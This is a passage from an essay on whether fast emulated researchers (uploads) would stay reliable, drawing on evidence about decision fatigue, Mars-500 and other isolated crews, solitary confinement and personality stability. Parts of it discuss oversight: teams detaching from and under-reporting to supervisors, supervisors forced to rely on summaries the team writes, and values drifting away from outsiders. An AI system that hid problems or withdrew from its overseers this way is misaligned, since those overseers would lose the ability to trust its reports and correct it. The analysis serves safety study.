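*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. Most of the rulings were on requests for parole, and the rest were on other requests, such as to move to another prison. The judges had about 22 years' experience on average. They stopped twice a day to eat, which divided the day into three sessions.

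At the start of a session, the judges granted about 65 per cent of requests. The share fell to almost zero by the end and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. Prisoners with similar records also did much better early in a session. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison sentence, the judges granted 52 to 63 per cent of requests heard among the first three in a session, depending on time served. For the last three, the range was 9 to 27 per cent.

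Danziger and colleagues suggest that making decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average, while refusing one took 5.2, and written rulings that granted requests were almost twice as long as those that refused them. When the analysis included both the number of cases and the minutes since the break, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This hints that deciding tires people, rather than the passage of time, but the two measures rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

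For a researcher, the equivalent of refusing parole is continuing with the current approach. Dropping that approach takes a decision and a justification, so a tired researcher might keep putting it off.

### Did the judges get tired?

Danziger and colleagues assumed that the order of cases was close to random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in 2011 after talking to participants in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole no matter how alert the judge is. Danziger and colleagues replied that approvals still fell over a session after they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. They did not report whether the fall was as large as it was without that control.

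Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern just by planning breaks sensibly. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, and 36 per cent ended in approval. Approvals took longer than refusals, as in the real data. Each session lasted up to an hour, and the judge took a break if the next case would not fit into the time left.

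With 15 minutes left in a session, the judge can finish almost any case. With five minutes left, the judge can finish 46 per cent of the refusals but only 12 per cent of the approvals, so approvals make up 13 per cent of the cases that can still be started. A case that would take too long opens the next session instead, and is more likely than usual to be an approval. In the simulation, the approval rate fell from about 45 per cent to near zero over a session, although the judge treated every prisoner alike.

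The simulated judge has to guess how long the next case will take, whereas Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges knew nothing about the next case beforehand. When Glöckner instead simulated a judge who could not guess, approvals fell by only about 15 percentage points, partly because he followed the original study in leaving out the last 5 per cent of cases in each session. He estimates that planning could explain a fall of 15 to 45 points, but concedes that it does not easily explain why judges were so lenient first thing in the morning. Planning would, however, explain why the number of cases predicted rulings better than the number of minutes, because its effect depends on a case's place in the session.

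In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, the psychologist Daniel Lakens goes further. He argues that the effect is too large for any psychological cause, because if people's judgment got this much worse before lunch, everyone would have noticed long ago. His argument is a good reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of tiredness.

Two of the original researchers later found a smaller effect in new records from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 parole rulings from 2005 to 2008, in which approvals fell from about 60 to 30 per cent over a session. Prisoners who came later had lawyers less often, as the critics had said, but approvals fell for prisoners both with and without lawyers. Later cases were about as long as earlier ones, and the fall was smaller but still substantial without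 the last three cases of each session. Both results count against Glöckner's explanation.

In the new data, prisoners whose cases came later were also more likely to return to prison. Meier and colleagues treat the order of cases as if it were random and conclude that parole prevents reoffending. They estimate that parole cut the chance of returning by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the order. That is surprisingly large, since only 42 per cent of all the prisoners returned, but the margin of error is wide. The later prisoners may instead have been worse risks in ways that the judges could see at the hearing but the files did not record. If so, part of the fall in approvals was good judgment. But Meier and colleagues found that 11 of 12 recorded characteristics did not vary with the order.

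Other courts do not always show the same pattern. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. The order of cases probably affects parole rulings, but much less than the original study suggested, and nobody has shown that tiredness is the reason.

### Does willpower run out?

Danziger and colleagues drew on a theory called ego depletion, which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and others developed in the 1990s. According to the theory, all self-control uses one limited resource, so resisting a biscuit leaves less of it for a difficult puzzle. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that takes self-control while another does an easy version. Both groups then do a second task that takes self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

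In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 such tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so the average of published results is too high. Glöckner reports that when Evan Carter and Michael McCullough corrected for this, they got estimates between −0.10 and 0.25.

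Twenty-three laboratories then ran the same experiment, following a plan published in advance, with 2,142 participants. People watched words on a screen and pressed a button whenever they saw the letter e. One group had to hold back if another vowel was close to the e. Everyone then did a second task that required them to ignore distracting information. The average effect, published in 2016, was 0.04 standard deviations, and chance could explain it.

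Baumeister objected that the letter task was a poor way to tire people. Kathleen Vohs, his longtime collaborator on the theory, led a larger test with different tasks in 36 laboratories. In the results, published in 2021, the effect among 3,531 participants was 0.06, which could also be due to chance.

The table's last column gives the chance that a random person from the tired group does worse than a random person from the rested group, assuming scores in both groups follow a bell curve.

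| Evidence | Effect in standard deviations | Chance that the tired person does worse |
|---|---|---|
| 198 tests combined in 2010 | 0.62 | 67% |
| The same literature, corrected for missing results | −0.10 to 0.25 | 47% to 57% |
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 36 laboratories, 2021 | 0.06 | 52% |

Glöckner calculated that the parole study's fall in approvals, from 65 to 5 per cent, is equivalent to an effect size of 1.96. Even the 2010 estimate is far too small to explain a fall that large.

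These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few minutes of effort can drain a reserve of willpower. They are weaker evidence about someone who has made hard decisions all day, because the tiring tasks were short.

### Nurses, doctors and analysts

Many studies of people at work report worse decisions as the day goes on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 of them, most from healthcare. The one most relevant to research judgment used 605,835 forecasts of company earnings by financial analysts. As analysts issued more forecasts in a day, their forecasts became less accurate and they relied more on rules of thumb. Forecasts are a good measure because they can be checked against the company's results. But analysts may start with the companies they know best, which would produce the same pattern without any tiredness.

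Doctors seem to prescribe more antibiotics late in a shift. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* gives the usual explanation that a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the visit quickly. But different patients may come at different times of day.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, criticise this literature for letting researchers decide afterwards what counts as fatigue. Shorter calls could mean that a nurse is too tired to ask questions, and longer calls could mean that the nurse is thinking more slowly, so either result would seem to confirm the theory.

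Their own study used a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers first explored 203,100 ratings by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons, then fixed their predictions and methods before the main test. They predicted that tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often, and would rate calls as more urgent out of caution.

One comparison was between nurses near the end of a shift and nurses who had just started, during the hours when morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The service assigns calls more or less at random at any given moment, so both groups get similar callers. The other comparison was between calls just before and just after a break, during busy periods. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

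This is stronger evidence than the parole study, because the researchers ruled out the main alternative explanations in advance. Andersson and colleagues accept that weaker effects, or effects in particular kinds of work, may exist. Nursing calls also differ from research, since a nurse gets a new caller every few minutes while a researcher may struggle with one problem all day. Still, if making decisions steadily wore out people's judgment, it should have shown in this job.

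### What is tiredness for?

People feel tired after hours of hard thinking, even if their decisions hold up. One explanation is that a substance builds up in the brain. In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had people spend more than six hours on either hard or easy versions of the same mental tasks. By the end, those on the hard versions had more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other, in a part of the brain involved in self-control. They also more often chose rewards that came sooner or took less effort. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that self-control becomes harder as glutamate builds up, though the experiment does not prove that glutamate caused the change in choices.

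Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that mental work becomes tiring because of what else the mind could be doing, not because something builds up or runs out. The parts of the mind that do hard thinking can work on only a few things at once, so working on one problem takes time from others. In their account, the feeling of effort rises with the value of those alternatives, and a task becomes tiring when something else starts to look more worthwhile. This would explain why a tired person can perk up when the work becomes interesting or better paid.

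Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on an economic model that is compatible with either explanation. It treats thinking as something a person buys at a price c, which rises with fatigue. If v is the value of an option and b is how often the person usually chooses it, the probability of choosing it is

b × exp(v/c) / (the sum of b × exp(v/c) over all the options)

Suppose a judge usually grants 36 per cent of requests, and in one strong case granting is worth one unit more than refusing. At c = 0.5, the judge grants that request 81 per cent of the time. If c rises to 2, this falls to 48 per cent, because the judge relies more on habit and less on the facts. In a weak case, where granting is worth one unit less than refusing, the same rise in c increases approvals from 7 to 25 per cent. A tired judge with fixed habits therefore refuses more strong requests and grants more weak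 ones. Approvals would fall to zero only if the habit changed, for example if the judge stopped looking into cases and refused everyone.

The speed factor does not appear in this formula, but the two explanations of tiredness have different consequences for an emulation:

| What the operator does | If chemicals build up | If motivation shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chemical build-up out of the model | Tiredness disappears | Tiredness remains |
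| Moves the emulation to another hard task | Little relief | Relief, if the new task is more attractive |
| Makes it wait years for a result | The wait is a rest | The project becomes harder to care about |
| Returns it to a rested state | Tiredness disappears | Tiredness disappears until the task grows stale again |

The third row matters most at high speed. A researcher at k = 1,000 who waits 19 subjective years for a one-week experiment has plenty of time to recover from any chemical build-up. But if tiredness depends on motivation, those years without results would make almost anything else look like a better use of time.

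If Kurzban and colleagues are right, editing out tiredness would also be risky. Like the upload without memory, an emulation that never got tired of an idea might pursue a dead end for far too long. The edit would also change what the emulation wants, and so would alter its values as well as its stamina.

### Starting again from a rested copy

Hanson's remedy is to replace the tired copy without changing the mind itself. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he writes that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent per minute, and that rest restores about 1 per cent per minute. An hour's work therefore reduces performance by 6 per cent, which six minutes of rest would restore. These rates can only apply to short stretches. At 0.1 per cent per minute, a person would be unable to do anything after 17 hours, but the volunteers who stayed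 awake for 62 hours could still do memory tests. Even over a normal shift, the Swedish nurses' ratings showed no sign of such a decline, although the study did not measure their accuracy.

Hanson expects emulations to do most work through short-lived copies like Shulman's, which he calls "spurs". Many would do a task lasting about a subjective hour and then end. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once and is copied the next morning. Whenever the surgeon at work gets tired, a fresh copy from that morning takes over between operations. Similarly, one emulation can take a holiday and a thousand copies can go to work with fresh memories of it.

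Hanson estimates that such copies cut costs by a factor of two or three. Very little of this saving can come from skipping short breaks, which take up only about a tenth of the working day. Most of it must come from skipping sleep and leisure, since an emulation that works twelve hours a day also occupies the computer for the other twelve.

As under Shulman's plan, replacing a copy discards what it has learned. A surgeon can accept this more easily than a researcher, because one operation seldom depends on the last. A researcher's next hour usually depends on the previous one, so each new copy has to read its predecessor's notes. On Hanson's figures, replacing the researcher every hour saves six minutes of rest. If the new copy needs more than six minutes to catch up, giving the old one a break would take less time.

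Replacing the researcher once a day saves eight hours of sleep, which leaves more time for reading notes, but the notes accumulate. If each day's notes take ten minutes to read, then after 48 days a copy from the original saved state needs eight hours to catch up, and replacement no longer saves time. At k = 1,000, those 48 days take 69 minutes of calendar time. The notes would also leave out many of the researcher's hunches and doubts, as they would for an upload without memory.

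Saving a new state after each night's sleep would avoid the reading, but it would also save any drift in values. A compromise is to keep one long-lived researcher who sleeps and learns, and to give short-lived copies only side tasks that can be summed up in a few lines, such as checking a proof. Resetting a language-model agent involves a similar choice, since it erases useful working notes along with accumulated errors.

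Parole hearings would suit short-lived copies better than most research would. Each prisoner could appear before a new copy of the judge, started from the same rested state, so it would no longer matter whether a hearing came before or after lunch. But any mistaken belief in that saved state would affect every ruling, and unless someone updated the state, the judge would never learn which released prisoners had gone back to prison.

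## Isolation: sealed crews, Antarctic winters and solitary confinement

An emulation that sleeps well and likes its work may still suffer from isolation. The closest human comparison is a voyage to Mars, where a radio message can take 20 minutes each way, so the crew waits 40 minutes for an answer. An emulation at k = 1,000 experiences the same wait when a person takes 2.4 seconds to reply. Most people take longer than that, so the emulation's contact with them would rarely be better than a Mars crew's contact with home.

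Cost largely determines whether a fast mind has company, and fast researchers need so much computing power that the first might well run alone. Sealed crews are the closest human model for a fast team, and prisoners in solitary confinement are the closest for a fast mind with nobody else at its speed.

### Six men in a chamber

In June 2010, six men entered sealed chambers in Moscow for Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars. They came out 520 days later, in November 2011. A team at k = 1,000 would live through 520 days in twelve and a half hours.

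Three of the men were Russian, two came from the European Space Agency and one was Chinese. They shared 550 cubic metres, did maintenance and experiments, and acted out a landing halfway through. From day 54 to day 470, mission control delayed its messages to them to simulate the distance to Mars. All six were paid volunteers, and they all stayed to the end although they could leave at any time.

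Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, gave the crew weekly questionnaires about mood and conflict, and a three-minute test of reaction time. On average, the men stayed well. The crew's mean depression score, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, rose from 1.5 in the first quarter of the mission to 2.8 in the last. Their confusion score rose from 4.6 to 7.7, while their ratings of stress and mental fatigue stayed low.

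These averages hide large differences between the men. One of them, whom Basner and colleagues call crew member e, reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, and they were mild to moderate in about one week in ten. His scores make up more than nine-tenths of the crew's total on that scale, so he accounts for most of the rise in the average. Crew member f developed insomnia, slept about six and a half hours a night and made most of the crew's errors on the reaction test. Another man's body clock settled into a 25-hour day, so he drifted in and out of step with the rest. Only two of the six showed no disturbance.

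Three men reported no symptoms of depression on any of the 74 occasions when they were asked, and their reports may have been accurate. But before the mission, Basner and colleagues had measured how much each man tended to present himself in a good light, and crew member e scored by far the lowest. He may have been the unhappiest of the crew, or only the most candid. The same doubt would apply to a team of emulations that reported feeling fine.

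The differences between the men appeared early and lasted throughout. Basner and colleagues conclude that a much shorter trial might reveal who copes badly. Such a trial would be very useful for emulations, because an operator could test a copy of the same mind that will do the work, while people who choose astronauts have to infer a candidate's behavior in space from his behavior on Earth. A trial as long as the first quarter of Mars-500, which lasted 130 days, would take about three hours at k = 1,000.

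None of these results measure research judgment directly, since a person can have quick reactions and a good mood and still be unable to drop a bad idea. They do show that people chosen for the task can spend 520 days with only five other people, and slow contact with everyone else, without breaking down.

Crew selection and preparation seem to matter. In an earlier simulation at the same institute, three crews who had not trained together shared the facility at various times. One member left on day 63 of his mission, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party.

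### What happened to the crew's values

Mars-500 is unusual because psychologists also measured what the men cared about. For *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, Sandal and Bye (2015) gave the crew a questionnaire every month. The men read descriptions of 21 people, such as a man who likes to make his own decisions, and answered "How much like you is this person?" for each. Their answers give scores for ten broad values.

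Sandal and Bye report changes in four values. The men came to put less weight on tradition, stimulation (novelty and challenge) and benevolence, and more on self-direction (independence in thought and action). The men also blamed more of the tension in the crew on differences in benevolence. In interviews after the mission, several described low mood and a lack of energy in the last quarter. This doesn't show in the averages from the weekly questionnaires, where the crew's score for vigour was highest in that quarter.

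The questionnaire defines benevolence as care for the people one deals with every day, so the fall in Mars-500 concerned the other five men. A separate value, universalism, covers the welfare of all people and of nature. Universalism is closer to what the upload proposal requires of a mind meant to protect humanity, and it was not among the four values that changed.

An earlier account of the same mission, Sandal's *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, reports a marked decline in how much the men valued achievement and tradition. They also came to see themselves as more alike and attributed less tension to their differences. Only the fall in tradition appears in both accounts. With six people, a change in one man's values or a different method of analysis can alter the result.

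Studies of other crews help to show which changes recur. *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* (Sandal, Smith and colleagues, 2019) compared Mars-500 with Mars-105, its 105-day rehearsal, and with 12 people on the International Space Station. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) analysed the space station data in more detail, including answers from before and after the flights. *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues) studied a Chinese crew of four.

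| Crew | Time isolated | Benevolence | Self-direction | Other values that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-105, six men | 105 days | Fell | Rose | |
| Mars-500, six men | 520 days | Fell | Rose | Tradition and stimulation fell |
| Space station, 12 men | 168 to 215 days | Fell, then recovered | No clear change | Power and hedonism rose, then fell back |
| Chinese crew of four | 180 days | Higher late on | | Power fell |

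The astronauts' benevolence scores were lowest around the middle of their missions, when Sandal and Smith's fitted curve dips by roughly a third of a point on a six-point scale. About a week after landing, they ranked their values almost as they had before the flight, except that power, meaning status and influence, mattered somewhat more to them. Universalism stayed their most important value and did not clearly change at any stage.

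This is fairly reassuring by the employer's standard, since the astronauts came back wanting much the same things as when they left. But they could talk to Earth without a noticeable delay, and a capsule replaced half of the crew every three months or so. The dip in benevolence coincided with one of these crew changes, so it may reflect the arrival of strangers and a new commander more than isolation.

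Self-direction may be more informative, because it rose in the two crews whose messages mission control delayed but not on the space station. This would fit the idea that slow contact, rather than confinement, makes people value independence. But the crews also differed in training, who joined and whether they were really in space, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a cause.

Sandal and Smith describe two ways surroundings can change values. Surroundings can remind people of something they lack. In Mars-105, interest in pleasure rose while the men were complaining about the food. More often, people care less about things they can't currently pursue. A man in a sealed chamber has few chances to follow his family's customs, which could explain why the importance of tradition fell.

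Values that adjust in this way may adjust back when the person goes home. But a fast team may have no return date, and its members would always find people outside hard to reach. If people stop valuing what they can't act on, these researchers could come to care less about those outside without ever hearing an argument for doing so. Their earlier selves would probably not endorse that change. Nobody has kept a crew isolated long enough to find out whether it happens.

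### Growing independent of mission control

The crew of Mars-500 reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with each other. Two men, labelled e and f, reported 85 per cent of them. Conflicts with mission control peaked around the simulated landing and were less common in the second half of the mission. The crew was also telling mission control less by then, so the decline may not mean that relations had improved.

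In *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) describe the Mars-500 crew's "detachment" from mission control. As the simulation went on, the men reported fewer of their needs and problems and made more decisions on their own, guided by the knowledge, values and goals of their small group. Mission control sometimes lacked the information to give useful advice. After a simulated loss of all contact, trust fell further, and each side increasingly acted on what it assumed about the other.

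Supolkina and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in SIRIUS-19, a simulated Moon mission in which three women and three men spent 120 days in the same chambers. For most of that time, each message took five minutes to arrive, but in the first and last ten days the crew could telephone without delay. They made 320 calls totalling 11 hours in the first ten days, and 34 calls totalling an hour and 17 minutes in the last ten.

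The telephone worked equally well both times, so the inconvenience of waiting can't explain the drop. Weekly video messages also fell, from 200 to fewer than 120, apart from a temporary rise around the landing. The crew mentioned problems less often and made fewer requests.

One harmless explanation is that a new crew has a lot to ask, and by the fourth month it knows how everything works. Supolkina and colleagues think this accounts for part of the decline, though they also suggest mental exhaustion. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a crew has stopped having problems or only stopped reporting them. A supervisor could find out by secretly planting faults in the equipment and checking how many the crew reports.

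Crew members react differently to delay. Gushin, Shved and colleagues (2012), in *Some psychophysiological and behavioral aspects of adaptation to simulated autonomous Mission*, examined the last 35 days of Mars-105, when mission control cut off supplies and restricted communication. Some of the men became more active and governed themselves, and their mood improved. Others continued "closing the communication channel", and their mood was considerably lower. A quiet team may therefore include both people who are thriving and people who have withdrawn.

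Detachment matters for the upload proposal because the outside world's safety may depend on what the team reports. In the hundred-years scenario, a community that hasn't solved the problem does little harm if it says so, but one used to settling its own difficulties may not think to. The parallel with the Mars crews is loose, because they stopped mentioning practical problems, not failures of their whole mission. But outsiders learn of large setbacks through the same habit of reporting that tells them about small ones.

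A high speed factor would also leave supervisors too little time to follow and answer the team's messages, a problem the simulations did not have. The SIRIUS-19 crew sent 38 hours and 35 minutes of video in 120 days. At k = 1,000, those 120 days take 2.9 hours, so at least 14 people would have to watch without a break to keep up. Mission control sent back 18 hours and 40 minutes of video, which its staff would have to record in the same 2.9 hours. Supervisors would have to read summaries instead, probably written by the team they were supervising.

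*Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, a NASA laboratory study, cites earlier evidence that delays of 50 seconds or more harmed people's well-being, team cohesion and performance. At k = 50, an emulation would experience a colleague's two-second pause before answering as 100 seconds, which is like a delay of 50 seconds in each direction. If that threshold is right, conversation with people would suffer at speeds far below k = 1,000.

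The threshold is uncertain because some of the evidence for it comes from an experiment with only three astronauts on the space station. Kintz and Palinkas report in *Communication delays impact behavior and performance aboard the International Space Station* that the astronauts thought the tasks were too few and not varied enough.

Delay is probably not the only cause of detachment. Bahbouh and Lacev (2014) describe early results that suggested a growing "psychological distance" between space station crews and mission control, although the two can talk freely. People who share a task and a confined space may start to see everyone else as outsiders. If so, slowing a team down for its meetings with supervisors would remove the delay but only partly reduce the detachment.

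### Do isolated crews stop disagreeing?

A team that grows apart from its supervisors can still catch its own mistakes if its members keep criticising each other. Groupthink, the tendency to agree for the sake of harmony instead of considering alternatives, would be especially harmful to fast researchers, who have few critics besides each other.

*Personal values and crew compatibility* (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011) looked for groupthink in the Mars-105 crew and found none. If anything, the men came to see their values as less alike, and the crew contained three subgroups with distinct values. The men attributed more tension to their differences in the last 35 days, when messages took 20 minutes each way and the crew planned more of its own work.

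The longer mission gives more cause for concern. In the early account of Mars-500, the men saw themselves as increasingly similar. They were also very reluctant to express negative feelings towards each other, and increasingly so towards the end, which may partly explain why they reported so few conflicts within the crew. In SIRIUS-19, the crew members also began to describe each other as more like themselves, and more of them chose each other as work partners. They chose each other less often for leisure, though, so they hadn't simply become better friends.

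Politeness is sensible when six people can't get away from each other for 17 months, and a crew can hold back personal complaints while still arguing about whether a valve is leaking. Researchers may find it harder to separate the two, since many of them take criticism of their ideas personally. The most useful measure would be how often crew members corrected each other's mistakes, but none of these studies counted that.

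### Antarctic winters

Isolation in Antarctica is less artificial than isolation in a laboratory. A small group stays at a research station through months of darkness and cold, and often no aircraft can reach them. *Brains in space* points out that most laboratory studies last less than 60 days and lack the danger and unpredictability of a real expedition.

In 2008, Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reviewed the psychology of polar expeditions. Expedition members commonly complained of poor sleep, trouble thinking, low mood and tension with other people. About 5 per cent met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. But many members came home healthier and more self-reliant, and felt they had grown by coping with a difficult situation.

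An emulated researcher who becomes more self-reliant after a hard year has changed in a way the earlier self would probably endorse, but self-reliance may also make them less inclined to ask for help or accept advice. It would be hard to keep the self-reliance without some of this detachment.

In 2019, Alexander Stahn and colleagues published brain scans of nine people who had spent 14 months at the German Antarctic station Neumayer III. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a review that includes their results, reports that the dentate gyrus had shrunk by an average of 7.2 per cent. The dentate gyrus is part of the hippocampus, which people need to form memories and find their way around. The expedition members also had less of a protein that supports neurons, and did worse on tests of spatial processing and selective attention. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* adds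 that parts of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, had lost volume.

Loneliness can't be blamed for all of this. *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history*, written by some of the same researchers, says that the expedition members faced several kinds of stress at once, including monotonous surroundings, physical isolation and social isolation. The hippocampus has many receptors for stress hormones, so stress of any kind could affect it. In people who wintered at another station, Concordia, several brain regions shrank but had partly recovered five months after the mission ended. The shrinkage was smaller in those who slept well.

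Shorter isolation seems less harmful. *Short-term isolation effects on the brain, cognitive performance, and sleep* reports no decline in thinking after 30 to 45 days, possibly because the participants exercised. After the 520 days of Mars-500, scans showed changes in the brain's wiring near a region that helps people understand what others are thinking. The researchers suspected that the cramped, unstimulating surroundings caused these changes.

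An emulation would show these effects only if its model included the slow processes that make brain tissue shrink, such as the response to stress hormones. Dalrymple's plan would leave out most of the brain's slow chemistry, so it might both protect an upload from this damage and prevent it from learning. A more faithful upload would need decent surroundings to avoid the damage.

### Solitary confinement

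Prisoners in solitary confinement have less company than members of a sealed crew. In the United States, they typically spend 22 or 23 hours a day locked in a cell, with very few visits, telephone calls or activities, according to *The population prevalence of solitary confinement*.

Many accounts of solitary confinement report serious harm. *Prisoners of Solitude*, a history of the subject, lists hallucinations, panic attacks, paranoia, confusion and memory loss among the effects that modern researchers describe. It cites interviews with 63 prisoners in England, more than half of whom had at least three symptoms from a list that included anger, insomnia, depression and difficulty concentrating. In California, prisoners in solitary accounted for nearly half of all prison suicides between 1999 and 2004.

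These figures don't show how much of the harm comes from being alone. Prisons often isolate people because they are violent, frightened or already ill, and such people would be more likely than others to suffer anywhere. To measure the effect of isolation itself, researchers need to follow isolated prisoners over time and compare them with similar prisoners who are not isolated.

In a study published in 2010, Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues gave standard psychological tests to about 250 men in Colorado prisons every few months for a year. Some of the men were in solitary confinement and others were in the general prison population, and both groups included men with and without mental illness. On average, the isolated men did not get worse, although the researchers had expected them to. All the groups improved slightly at first and then stayed about the same, but the isolated men had more symptoms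 than the others from the beginning.

The study met strong criticism, particularly from the psychologist Craig Haney and the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian, who had spent decades studying isolated prisoners. Haney argued that the comparison was compromised. Some men in the ordinary prison population spent part of the year in punishment cells, and some isolated men left solitary early. Most had also spent time in isolation before their first test. Grassian objected to relying on questionnaires, since prisoners have reasons to hide their distress and may not trust the person asking. He also pointed to psychiatric emergencies that the test scores did not reflect.

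O'Keefe and colleagues replied that they had used well-established tests and had also collected ratings from prison clinicians and officers, so their results did not depend only on prisoners' own reports. They warned against applying the findings to harsher prisons and denied that the study was an argument for solitary confinement.

Movement between the groups, one of Haney's objections, would make them look more alike, but it would not stop the isolated men from getting worse over the year. Earlier isolation, another of his objections, could explain why the tests didn't show them getting worse, if most of the damage happens in the first days or weeks and the men had already suffered it by the first test. The study is therefore decent evidence against a steady decline over a year of isolation, but much weaker evidence against early damage.

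Later reviews have found harm on average, though its size varies. Two meta-analyses that Robert Morgan and colleagues published together in 2016 found small to moderate effects. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared prisoners who had been in solitary with prisoners who had not. It found more psychological symptoms among the isolated prisoners, and signs of more self-harm and more deaths, especially by suicide.

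The effects also vary with the prisoner and the symptom. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* reports that prisoners in punishment cells were more hostile and more sensitive to slights than other prisoners, but not clearly more depressed, anxious or paranoid. In another study, mentally ill prisoners in such cells were far more distressed than those without a mental illness, by 1.16 standard deviations. Mentally ill prisoners are more distressed elsewhere too, so that gap does not measure the harm isolation does.

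An isolated upload at k = 1,000 would live through the year of the Colorado study in less than nine hours. At 10,000 times human speed, the speed of the imagined upload that goes insane in the 2025 LessWrong post, the year would take 53 minutes. The prison evidence doesn't suggest that every isolated mind would break down within a year, but it is ample reason not to take that risk with any particular one.

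### What better surroundings would remove

A sensible operator would not keep an emulation in the conditions that prisoners and sealed crews live in. A virtual office can have windows, gardens and good food at no extra risk, and the emulation's library can hold every book ever scanned. This would remove much of the monotony that may have harmed the people in Antarctica.

| Condition | Sealed crew | Prisoner in solitary | Fast team in a good virtual world |
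|---|---|---|---|
| Company at the same speed | A few people | Almost none | A few people, or copies |
| Monotonous surroundings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slow contact with outsiders | Yes | Very little contact | Yes, and much slower |
| Chosen for the task | Yes | No | Presumably |
| Free to leave | Yes | No | Only if the operator allows it |

The human studies can't show exactly how much each improvement would help, because they change several conditions at once. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes a recent NASA simulation in which four volunteers lived for over a year without windows, outside sounds or real-time calls. Combining these conditions imitates a Mars mission well, but makes it hard to separate the effect of having no windows from the effect of having no calls.

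Selection makes it harder to generalize from these crews. *Examining personal values in extreme environment contexts* compared mountaineers, soldiers, people who had wintered in Antarctica and the Mars crews. All four groups highly valued self-direction and stimulation. Such people may enjoy a year of independence that would make others miserable, and may also be more willing than most to stop listening to mission control. Scientists who volunteer for uploading could well have similar values, and if so, the crews would be a better guide to them than average people would be.

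The freedom to leave also matters, and a speed-up could take it away by accident. If an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human asks its operator for a break and the operator takes a minute to respond, the emulation waits almost 17 subjective hours. It would need a control to pause or slow itself without waiting for permission.

Companions running at the same speed would probably prevent the worst effects of solitary confinement. An operator who could afford to scan only one researcher could run several copies, using more computing power, though the copies would have the same memories and blind spots and might soon run out of things to tell each other. But people can become detached even when they have company. The Mars-500 men did so with five companions each, and the SIRIUS-19 crew grew closer as workmates while talking less and less to mission control.

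Pleasant surroundings might make detachment worse. A crew in a cramped chamber looks forward to going home, but a team that has everything it wants inside has less reason to think about the outside world. Supervisors could require contact as part of the work, for example by having the team explain each major decision to an outsider before acting on it. Because the team runs faster than the outsider, it would have to slow down for each explanation or spend weeks of its own time on it.

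Even a well-designed virtual world would lack new people. The space station gets new crew members about every three months. At k = 1,000, three months pass in a little over two hours, so the operator would have to upload a new group of researchers eleven times a day to match that rate.

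## Values and scientific judgment over decades

Even with pleasant surroundings and plenty of company, a fast team could change simply because it lives for so long. At k = 1,000, fifty subjective years pass in 18 calendar days, so a researcher's whole career could pass while an operator is on holiday.

Psychologists have followed some people for fifty years or more, but most of these studies measured personality. The evidence about values covers shorter periods, and the evidence about research judgment comes mainly from publication records.

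### Keeping one's place and staying the same

Rank-order stability is how well people keep their places relative to each other. Psychologists measure it with a correlation, which is 1 if everybody keeps the same place and 0 if the first scores are useless for predicting the second. Average change is how far the group's average score moves. The W. W. Norton textbook *Personality Development* gives the example of three children who score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness, and 40, 60 and 80 as young adults. Their rank order is perfectly stable, although each has gained 20 points.

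A high correlation would therefore do little to reassure someone supervising a fast team. If every member came to care less about people outside it by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 correlations from 152 studies. Over about seven years, the correlation between earlier and later trait scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 at college age and 0.64 at 30, and levelled off at around 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), an update led by Wiebke Bleidorn, covers studies published since 2005 and finds that stability increases little after age 25. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, stability fell after 50 among 15,465 Australians, but results in Germany were less consistent. On the newer evidence,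 an operator would gain little stability by uploading a 60-year-old instead of a 30-year-old.

All these correlations are too low, because questionnaires are imprecise and people's answers vary a little from one day to the next. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) separates this noise from real change with a simple model:

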